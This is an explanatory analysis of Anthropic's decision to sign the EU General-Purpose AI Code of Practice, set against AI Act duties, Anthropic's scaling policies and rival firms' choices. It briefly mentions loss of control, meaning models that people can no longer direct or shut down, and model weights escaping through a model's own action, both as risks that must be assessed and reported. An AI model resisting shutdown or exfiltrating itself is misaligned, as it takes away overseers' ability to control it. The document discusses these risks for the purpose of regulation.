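# Anthropic's decision to sign the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

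## What the Code is and what a signature commits a company to

On 21 July 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that it intended to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists the company as a full signatory.

The Code is a voluntary document that AI developers can use to show that they comply with the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose AI models. The Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and has been in force since August 2024. General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The legal duties fall on a model's provider, the company that develops it and places it on the EU market.

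### What the law requires

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. It must give businesses that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

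Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute online edition) gives providers of these models four additional duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, which tries to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

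These obligations take up less than a page of law. Article 55 does not specify which tests reflect the state of the art or how many days amount to undue delay, and the Code provides one set of answers to those questions.

### Who wrote it

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the process began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states. The experts held three rounds of consultation and reviewed over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. Article 56 of the Act, which covers codes of practice, set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, about ten weeks late and only three weeks before the duties began to apply.

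The Code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright track Article 53 and apply to all providers. The third, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, tracks Article 55 and sets out ten commitments, each with detailed measures. Nine of the thirteen experts, including Samwald and Bengio, wrote it. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they had assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the frontier, and urged the Commission to adjust it.

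### What a signature does in law

Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider, whether or not it signs the Code. The Code adds no duties to those articles and is one way for a company to show that it meets them. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose. The Act attaches a separate legal effect, a "presumption of conformity", to harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard counts as compliant with the duties it covers unless the authority can show otherwise.

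Under Article 53(4) of the Act, providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears, but only compliance with a harmonised standard gives them a presumption of conformity. Article 55(2) applies the same rule to systemic-risk models, and Recital 117, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, makes the same distinction. Despite this wording, some commentators have credited the Code with the presumption. The legal publisher LexisNexis did so in a note on the first draft, as did an early version of the Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to Codes of Practice for the AI Act*.

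The only support for the other reading was in Article 56, which originally allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the Union. That sounds like more than a means of proof. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted this power on the ground that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A year earlier, the opening objectives of the Code's safety chapter had already stated that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

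By signing the Code, a provider signals its intent to adhere to it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Someone with authority to bind the company has to sign the form. In return, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company that doesn't sign must report its own measures and explain why they suffice, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works. A company can sign only some chapters, but it loses the benefit of signing for the others. It can withdraw its signature at any time.

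Breaking the Code does not lead directly to a fine, because it is not among the grounds listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Those grounds are breaches of the Act itself, false or missing answers to a request for information, failure to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, and failure to give access to a model. But a signatory that departs from the Code weakens the evidence it chose to show that it meets Article 55, and the AI Office has announced that it will look at whether signatories follow the Code.

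### The safety and security chapter

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged this chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects of frontier developers. It begins with the Safety and Security Framework, the document in which a signatory sets out how it assesses and reduces systemic risks and which ones it accepts. The Framework must name the points in a model's development that trigger extra testing. For each risk with defined tiers, it must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. The company reviews the Framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework has become inadequate or its staff are not following it.

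Next comes the identification of risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model helps someone to carry out an attack or cause an accident;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure;
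- harmful manipulation, where a model serves to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers.

The company must then look for further systemic risks from its model, starting from broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights. The Code's examples include risks to privacy and public mental health, and concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could occur.

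To analyse a risk, a signatory combines outside information, tests of the model, modelling of the pathways to harm, and an estimate of the harm's probability and severity. The tests must be at least state of the art and include open-ended probing for unexpected behaviour. The estimate can be much cruder, such as a verbal score of "moderate". Monitoring continues after release. Unless the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed as safe, the signatory must support this monitoring by giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released versions and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the ground rules, and it can ordinarily delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

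The chapter's strictest requirement, at least on paper, is that a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess again, and where necessary restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it from the market. For the four named risks, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, and leave a safety margin for errors in its own tests. But the company decides where the tiers lie, and the Code contains no common threshold for, say, how much help with a biological weapon is too much. It does require a written justification that the AI Office can read and challenge.

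The Code again sets the goal for safeguards and lets the company choose the method. Safety measures, such as filtering inputs and outputs or training a model to refuse certain requests, must withstand deliberate attack. Security measures must protect the model from theft by insiders and by outside groups, which the glossary describes as about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to EUR 1 million and no prior access. This minimum does not include state intelligence services, but the company must add any other attacker it has reason to expect. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

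The company reports the results to the AI Office in a Model Report for each model. The main part is a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with the conditions under which that argument would fail. The report also contains all evaluation results relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's first message), and any available reports by outside evaluators. If no independent evaluator took part, the company must justify that. It must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the following six months, including with the help of other AI systems. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless the model is unchanged, a stronger one is due in less than a month, or the model counts as no riskier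 than one already assessed as safe.

A signatory must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning and monitoring systemic risk, and for assuring the board that the process works. The simplest accepted way to meet this commitment is to put a board committee in charge of oversight and assign monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The drafters consider a ban on retaliation against staff who take concerns to the authorities one sign of a healthy risk culture.

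Serious incidents have their own reporting deadlines, which run from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The first report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's parameters, or their escape by the model's own action), and ten days for a death. The company has fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. It then reports every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. In exceptional circumstances, the company may file the first report later.

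### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The difference between the two audiences is large.

| Document | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Framework and its updates | Full text without redactions, within five business days of the company's internal approval | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model Report | Full text by the day of release; redactions only where national security law requires them | A summary of results and safeguards, on the same condition |
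| Serious-incident reports | Initial, interim and final reports, with copies to national authorities where applicable | No duty to publish |
| Detailed records on architecture, evaluations and safeguards | On request, for at least ten years after release | No duty to publish |

A company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary", and the company is the first to judge whether it is necessary. It may leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that poses no more risk than one that has already passed assessment. Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to keep what it receives confidential, so outsiders who want to check a signatory's reasoning will usually have only the published summary.

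### The transparency and copyright chapters

Under the transparency chapter, a signatory commits to filling in a standard Model Documentation Form before release, keeping it current and retaining it for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The form covers the model's architecture and size, its licence and intended uses, the source and type of its training data, and the computing power and energy that went into it. The AI Office can ask for the form at any time. Companies building on the model can ask for the parts that concern them, and the signatory should respond within 14 days unless it has a legitimate reason for delay. Publishing the information is recommended but not required.

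Signatories of the copyright chapter adopt a written copyright policy and name the people responsible for it. Their web crawlers, the programs that gather training material from the internet, must not bypass paywalls and must skip sites that European authorities have identified as persistent infringers. The crawlers must also obey machine-readable refusals such as robots.txt, a file where a website's owner lists what crawlers should not access. Signatories also take technical steps to keep their models from reproducing protected works, forbid infringing uses in their terms, and give rightsholders a contact point for complaints. The chapter does not settle whether training on protected works is lawful, which the Future of Life Institute notes depends on national courts and the Court of Justice of the EU.

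### A worked example

Suppose a signatory notifies the Commission on Monday 1 March 2027 that it has a model with systemic risk, and plans to release the model on Thursday 1 April. The company must confirm its Framework, meaning that the document passes the company's own approval procedure, within four weeks of the notice (by 29 March) and at least two weeks before release (by 18 March). The deadline is therefore 18 March. If the company confirms the Framework that day, it must give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days, by Thursday 25 March. If the release were planned for June, the four-week limit would come first and the deadline for confirmation would be 29 March.

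The Model Report is due by 1 April. The company can take up to 15 more business days, until 22 April, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and the company immediately submits an interim report with its reasons for going ahead with the release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. If the model remains among the company's most capable and none of the exceptions applies, an updated report is due by 1 October. None of these steps requires the AI Office to approve the release. The AI Office receives the Framework a week before the launch and may not receive the full Model Report until three weeks after it, so it can influence the company mainly after the release.

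### Dates and fines

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, under Article 113(b) of the Act. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply under Article 111(3), as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. The later date applies to the models the Code's drafters named as typical of the frontier in July 2025, including Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3.

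The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. The AI Office promised that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission can now demand information, gain access to models, order recalls and impose fines. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with EUR 10 billion in turnover would risk up to EUR 300 million.

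The July 2026 amendments did not change these terms, the dates for general-purpose models, or Articles 53, 55 and 101. They postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes certain uses in products and public services, to December 2027 and August 2028. Some news of a "delay to the AI Act" refers to that postponement. The relevant change for signatories is the new Article 56(6), under which the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its findings. Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one by implementing act no longer exists. The recitals of the amending law address this gap by stating that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

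## Anthropic's stated reasons, tested one by one

Anthropic made its announcement eleven days after the Commission published the Code and twelve days before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It wrote that "after review" it "intends to sign". The wording may simply reflect the timetable, since *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act’s code of practice for AI models* (MLex, 2025) reports that the Code still needed formal approval before it could serve as an official tool under the AI Act. Mistral and OpenAI had already committed to signing, and Meta had refused.

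Anthropic also wrote in the post that the Act and the Code will help Europe use AI for innovation and competitiveness "if thoughtfully implemented". This condition applies to the promised benefits, not to the signature, and Anthropic did not explain what it would count as thoughtless implementation. The phrase therefore doesn't indicate when the company might withdraw.

Anthropic makes four claims in the rest of the post: that the industry needs transparency rules that hold companies to account, that the Code builds on Anthropic's own safety policy, that rules must stay flexible, and that safety rules are compatible with European growth.

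### Transparency and accountability

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had argued for transparency rules in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). It proposed legal duties for only the largest developers, for instance those with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Each would publish a "Secure Development Framework", a plan for assessing and reducing unreasonable risks. The plan would have to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from misaligned models acting on their own. With each release, the developer would also publish a system card summarizing its tests, their results and the safeguards it had added. It would certify that it was following its framework, and lying about this would be illegal.

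The argument for putting this into law was that leading companies already did much of it voluntarily but could stop. A legal duty would keep them from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful.

The Code meets this aim only in part. It sets a real baseline for accountability to the AI Office but does little to make companies accountable to anyone else. Anthropic asked for "public visibility into safety practices" on 7 July and used nearly the same words on 21 July. Under the Code, the public gets summaries at most. Anthropic's proposal would have put the framework itself on a public website, with redactions for sensitive information. But the proposal relied on companies to certify their own compliance, whereas the Code gives a regulator the unredacted reasoning and the chance to challenge it.

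Anthropic publishes more than the Code requires, including its safety policies and system cards, so the gap matters more for signatories that would rather publish less. Anthropic's post also called the Code's Frameworks "mandatory", which is true only for companies that sign, since Article 55 doesn't prescribe a Framework.

In a later policy framework written mainly for the US government, Anthropic (2026) stated that transparency alone "is not sufficient" and that "self-assessment is not enough". It proposed that large developers engage at least one independent evaluator to read the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it. It also set out ways for a government agency to block or deter the release of dangerous models. The Code already requires independent evaluators, but according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a signatory can do without them if its model has proved comparably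 safe to an earlier one, or if it cannot secure any after reasonable efforts. The Code does not require the kind of published review that Anthropic now favours.

### The link to Anthropic's own safety policy

The second claim is that the Code's Frameworks "build upon" Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023. Until 2026, if tests showed that a model had reached the threshold for a dangerous capability, the RSP required Anthropic to apply a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL).

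The claim is historically sound, though Anthropic shares the credit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the idea of such policies to METR itself and counts twelve companies that had them by December 2025. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund describe these policies as a foundation for the EU's rules and for laws in California and New York.

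The Code required Anthropic to address two risks on which it had no firm commitments, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the final Code with RSP 2.2, the version in force in July 2025. Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic had firm commitments on two other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI systems that carry out AI research autonomously. It was still evaluating cyber operations, and it had considered highly persuasive AI but left it out as "not yet sufficiently understood". Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also covers manipulation, according to METR.

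The Code's method was also more systematic than Anthropic's. RSP 2.2 did not specify how Anthropic would find new kinds of risk before a release, although the company ran adversarial tests and paid outsiders to report flaws. It described Anthropic's threat modelling in general terms, without the written scenarios that the Code requires.

Anthropic's governance needed less change. The Future of Life Institute (2025) noted that the company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer already decided whether a model could go ahead, then referred the decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Staff could report breaches anonymously. Signing made a larger change to who had a right to the evidence. Anthropic had already promised to publish key information and to notify the US government when a model needed protections above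 the second safety level, but no European authority was entitled to a full report.

Another difference is that the Code requires a Model Report even when the RSP doesn't require a comprehensive capability assessment. After signing, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it decided didn't need such an assessment under the RSP because it was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors. Anthropic relied instead on automated tests and comparisons with earlier models.

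### The RSP and the law part ways

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it had said the Code built on. According to version 3.0 (2026), earlier versions had committed the company to reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new version drops that promise. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

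In return, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as hard commitments. It also promised Risk Reports every three to six months that explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

Reactions differed over how much Anthropic had given up. The blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* refers to broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse the change, though it again gave the company the highest overall grade of the nine it assessed, a C+. Williams and Freund began with a negative view and became more favourable. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and that since the policy's second version a footnote had allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor was about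 to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. The old commitment was therefore weaker than Anthropic later described it. Williams and Freund would still rather have an honest account of the constraints than a promise the company would not keep.

In a less noticed passage of version 3.0 that is important for the Code, Anthropic says it wants the RSP to stay focused on the most extreme risks and will meet legal requirements that "exceed or differ from" the policy through "separate documents". The main one is the Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF), published on 19 December 2025, shortly before California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect. When Anthropic introduced the FCF, it called it its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", without naming the EU. A later Anthropic text about the new RSP, carried by MarketNews, includes the AI Act's codes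 of practice among the requirements that Anthropic addresses through public documents such as the FCF.

The FCF's terms also resemble those in both EU and California law. The March 2026 version, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, uses the AI Act's term "systemic risk" and applies it to any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths, or financial damage of $1 billion. Those figures closely match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Like the Code, the FCF sets tiers for each systemic risk, with safety margins, as the basis for judging which remaining risks are acceptable.

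The list of risks in Anthropic's December announcement did not include harmful manipulation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), a news report from the same day, doesn't mention it either. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic had added it to the description of the FCF on its transparency page. The March update is the most likely occasion for the change, and the Code is the most likely reason, but both are inferences. The table compares Anthropic's documents with the four risks that every signatory must assess.

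| Risk named in the Code | RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | RSP 3.0 (February 2026) | FCF as announced (December 2025) | FCF as described in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Chemical and biological only | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Threshold for automated AI research | Thresholds for sabotage and automated research | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber offence | Under evaluation | No | Yes | Yes |
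| Harmful manipulation | No | No | Not listed | Yes |

The claim that the Code builds on the RSP was therefore more accurate in 2025 than it is now. The RSP has moved further from the Code's list of risks, and anyone who wants to know how Anthropic meets its European duties has to read the FCF. Yet the change also supports the case for signing. Anthropic explained its reversal openly, but the promise was voluntary and no one outside the company could have stopped Anthropic from revising it. Its duties under Article 55 remained in place. Anthropic had made the same point about SB 53, arguing that a law stops companies from quietly abandoning such commitments later.

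The FCF may still fall short of the Code in two respects. First, according to the Future of Life Institute, the FCF mainly covers models released outside the company, and processes for some internal uses are still in development. The Code applies its test of acceptable risk to development and use as well as to sale. Second, neither the FCF nor the RSP sets out specific steps for finding new kinds of risk before release. These findings concern the public documents, and the Framework that Anthropic gives to the AI Office may contain more.

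### Flexible rules and who writes them

Anthropic argued for flexibility first from its own experience of revising the RSP several times in nearly two years, most recently to clarify which attackers its ASL-3 security measures had to withstand. It also argued that different systemic risks need different assessment methods, and that the industry was still working them out. In its transparency proposal, it had warned that "rigid government-imposed standards" would be counterproductive because methods for testing models become outdated within months.

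A fixed list of tests would become outdated, but the example of the attackers shows why companies should not have complete freedom. When a company changes its list of attackers, it changes how much protection it has promised, and a clarification can narrow that commitment as easily as make it more precise. The Code limits this choice by setting a minimum list of attackers.

Anthropic said that "third-party organizations like the Frontier Model Forum", which develop common safety practices and evaluation standards, have a critical role in this process. The term "third-party" overstates the Forum's independence from Anthropic, which on its transparency page calls the Forum an industry organisation and itself a founding member. The Code requires tests that are at least state of the art, so companies that agree on common practices through the Forum also help determine what the regulator can expect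 of them.

Evidence suggests that standards written by companies tend to be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored published commitments in four areas. The median score in each was between 16% and 21%, and a company that combined the industry's best commitments would have scored only 54% overall. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published about five months after Anthropic's announcement, reviewers judged that safety practices across the industry still fell short of the Code and similar standards, particularly on independent oversight, transparent threat modelling and measurable thresholds.

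The scores also help show where flexibility is justified. The gap between the best commitments and the median was widest in governance, at 75% against 20%. In risk analysis, even the best reached 39%. The study suggests that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis may depend on methods that researchers are still developing. That supports Anthropic's argument for flexibility in tests and risk estimates, but it gives much less reason to let companies decide whether to have an internal auditor or a board committee.

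Lawmakers can also copy what companies already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules through June 2026, found that US states passed modest bills that mirrored industry practice, while the most ambitious bills failed. The Code doesn't entirely fit that pattern. Its drafters consulted well beyond the industry and required Anthropic to assess a risk it had chosen to leave out of its own policy.

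Anthropic has acknowledged part of the problem. When it endorsed SB 53, it wrote that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology advances, which would give them some of the flexibility. RSP 3.0 concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's", and proposes as the preferred remedy that third parties judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. Under the Code, the AI Office does this, so the value of flexible rules depends heavily on whether its staff have the expertise to reject a poor argument.

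### Safety rules and European growth

Anthropic's economic argument opens by citing "a recent analysis" that found AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. The text of the post does not name the analysis or explain its method. As Anthropic presents it, the figure is an estimate of what AI might contribute, not of any effect of the Code. A critic who thought regulation would slow AI adoption could cite the same figure as the amount at stake.

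The post's examples have a similar weakness. Anthropic mentions faster drug discovery at Novo Nordisk, legal work at Legora, and the European Parliament's use of AI to open decades of archives to citizens. These show that European organisations found uses for AI, but all three were under way before the duties for general-purpose models applied, so they aren't evidence that the Code helped.

Anthropic made a better argument in its transparency proposal, warning that a single catastrophic failure "could halt progress for decades". If the Code makes such a failure less likely, it could protect growth even after compliance costs. Anthropic gave no estimate of either the costs or the reduction in risk, so the claim is plausible but unproven. Testing it would require evidence on whether the Code delays releases in Europe or makes customers more willing to buy.

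Anthropic didn't mention any commercial interest of its own in signing. PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* took the trillion-euro figure as a sign of the financial incentive to keep access to European markets. That inference overstates the benefit of signing, because the legal duties apply whether or not Anthropic signs. A more likely benefit is predictable supervision with fewer requests for information. Anthropic may also gain if the rules require competitors to adopt practices it has already paid for. These two benefits are also inferences, and neither would make the stated reasons false.

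### What the post leaves out

Anthropic signed all three chapters of the Code, but it defends only some of their contents in its post. The post discusses the Safety and Security Frameworks at length and names only one of the four compulsory risks, that of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's statement doesn't discuss the copyright chapter, and none of its four arguments explains why the company accepted that chapter's commitments on web crawlers, infringing outputs and complaints from rightsholders. Anthropic says on its transparency page that its crawler identifies itself openly and respects robots.txt. That may have made the chapter easier to accept, but Anthropic has not given it as a reason for signing.

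## Signing in full, signing one chapter and refusing

Anthropic was one of seven prominent developers that took a public position on the Code in the three weeks after its publication. Five chose to sign in full, xAI signed one chapter and Meta refused. The choice determines how a company proves that it obeys the AI Act. A full signatory can rely on the Code for all its duties under Articles 53 and 55. xAI can rely on it only for Article 55, and the European Commission expects xAI to meet its transparency and copyright duties through "alternative adequate means". Meta has to use such means to prove that it meets all its duties.

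A company remains subject to the regulator whichever of these positions it takes. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) reports that the Commission sent questions about copyright to more than 30 AI companies in September 2026. Only 21 companies were then on the Commission's list of full signatories. Signing does have advantages. When the Commission confirmed the Code, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works out how to apply the Code consistently.

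### Full signatures

The French developer Mistral committed first. OpenAI followed on 11 July 2025, the day after the code was published, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). OpenAI's commitment was conditional on the AI Board approving the current version.

OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* presents the Code as an extension of the company's existing practices, such as publishing system cards and following its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. Much of the statement is about business. OpenAI described EU countries as among its top markets, announced a European programme covering data centres, schools and government partnerships, and complained that regulation had too often taken "the limelight" in Europe. It also wanted compliance to be as simple as possible for start-ups.

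Microsoft was more tentative. Its president, Brad Smith, said in July that the company would likely sign, according to Shah's Reuters report, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI*. Microsoft appeared among the first signatories on 1 August. Shah does not give Smith's reasons, and MLex's notices do not give Mistral's.

Anthropic announced on 21 July that it would sign, three days after Meta's refusal and nine days before Google's decision. Signing did not require Anthropic to depart from a common industry position.

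Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced on 30 July that the company would sign, Kroet (2025) reported. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) adds that it would not opt out of any measure. However, Google said in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it remained "concerned that the AI Act and Code risk slowing Europe's development and deployment". It objected to any departure from EU copyright law, steps that would slow approvals and rules that might reveal trade secrets. Google also argued for prompt deployment by citing an estimate that AI could add €1.4 trillion a year to the European economy by 2034. Anthropic had used a similar figure to welcome the Code.

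Google's complaints about delays and trade secrets need qualifying. The Code does not make a release wait for the AI Office's approval, so any delay would come from the time a company needs to prepare its evidence. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, suggested that some advanced models might reach Europe a few weeks late for this reason. Signatories can keep trade secrets from the public but not from the AI Office, so the risk Google raises depends on how well the AI Office protects what it receives.

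### xAI's single chapter

On 31 July xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted by Shah, it called the copyright provisions "clearly (an) over-reach" and said that other parts of the Act and the Code, which it did not identify, were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". xAI thus accepted the longest and most demanding chapter but rejected the two that apply to every provider.

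xAI still owes everything in Article 53: technical documentation, information for businesses that build on its models, a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. What it gave up is a ready-made way to show that it does the first three. It can design its own documentation and its own policy, but it has to be able to explain why they are good enough. The summary is different, because the Commission's template for it is mandatory for all providers, as the law firm Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force and Final GPAI Code* explains.

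xAI has filed that summary. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July 2026, six days before the model went on the EU market. The company, now called SpacexAI, updated it for Grok 4.6 on 12 August. In the new version, SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), it ticked "No" where the template asks whether it has signed a code with commitments to respect copyright opt-outs. Its position had not changed in a year.

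The measures SpacexAI describes instead are similar to the Code's but less strict. The company says it respects instructions not to use crawled web pages for training and leaves out posts by X users who have opted out. Although the template is meant to list the opt-out protocols a provider honours, SpacexAI names none, not even robots.txt. It treats a US government list of notorious piracy sites as "a signal" when deciding what to exclude, whereas signatories must exclude those that European authorities have identified.

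xAI's charge of "over-reach" is hard to accept for the whole copyright chapter, because Article 53 itself requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* also points out that the chapter's ban on bypassing technical protection refers to a definition in a 2001 EU directive. The objection is stronger against the commitments to prevent infringing outputs and handle rightsholders' complaints, which Article 53 doesn't mention. The chapter was a compromise. According to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), rightsholders wanted strict technical measures, developers wanted more freedom, and the law was uncertain enough to leave room for both.

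### Meta's refusal

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced Meta's refusal to sign in a LinkedIn post on 18 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his claims that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not cite a particular measure for either claim.

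**Legal uncertainty.** Meta had a point about timing. On 11 July the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) warned that the Code was no "safe harbour" and that the Commission had not yet released its guidelines or the template for training summaries. But the Commission published the guidelines the day Meta refused to sign, and the template was available by the time the duties took effect, according to Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025).

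Other uncertainties will last longer. Crowell & Moring note that a company that follows the copyright chapter exactly still has to check its policy against each member state's version of EU copyright law. The safety chapter gives no figure for an "adequate" number of independent evaluators, and a company can't be sure in advance that the AI Office will accept the risk tiers the company sets.

But most of this uncertainty comes from the Act, which binds Meta anyway. Article 55 is vaguer than the Code on all these points. According to MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice for general-purpose AI* (2025), the Commission's position is that the Code will be the benchmark for showing compliance. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* adds that companies that don't sign will face more inspections. Refusing leaves Meta with the same open questions but fewer agreed answers to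 them. Meta does avoid a second set of promises for the AI Office to check, which a company that expects to disagree with the AI Office might reasonably value.

**Going beyond the Act.** The Code is meant to help providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones", according to a passage quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Some measures fit that aim better than others. The deadlines for incident reports define what it means to report "without undue delay", and the requirement to name the attackers that security must withstand helps define "adequate" cybersecurity. Both interpret duties already in Article 55.

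The governance measures have less basis in the text of Article 55, which does not mention a board-level body to oversee systemic risk, an internal audit role, protection for staff who raise concerns or access for independent evaluators. One can defend them all as ways to assess and mitigate risk, but a company could also reasonably read Article 55 as leaving them optional. Meta's complaint that the Code goes "far beyond" the AI Act therefore has some justification on these measures, though "far beyond" is an overstatement.

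The usual reply is that the Code is voluntary, and that even signatories can take a different approach if they show equal or better safety, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* explains. Meta's best answer is that the Code stops being fully voluntary once the regulator uses it as the benchmark for everyone. If the AI Office treated every departure from the Code's measures as a failing, the Code would in effect bind companies that never accepted it to measures that no legislature adopted. Whether this happens depends on how willing the AI Office is to accept different methods.

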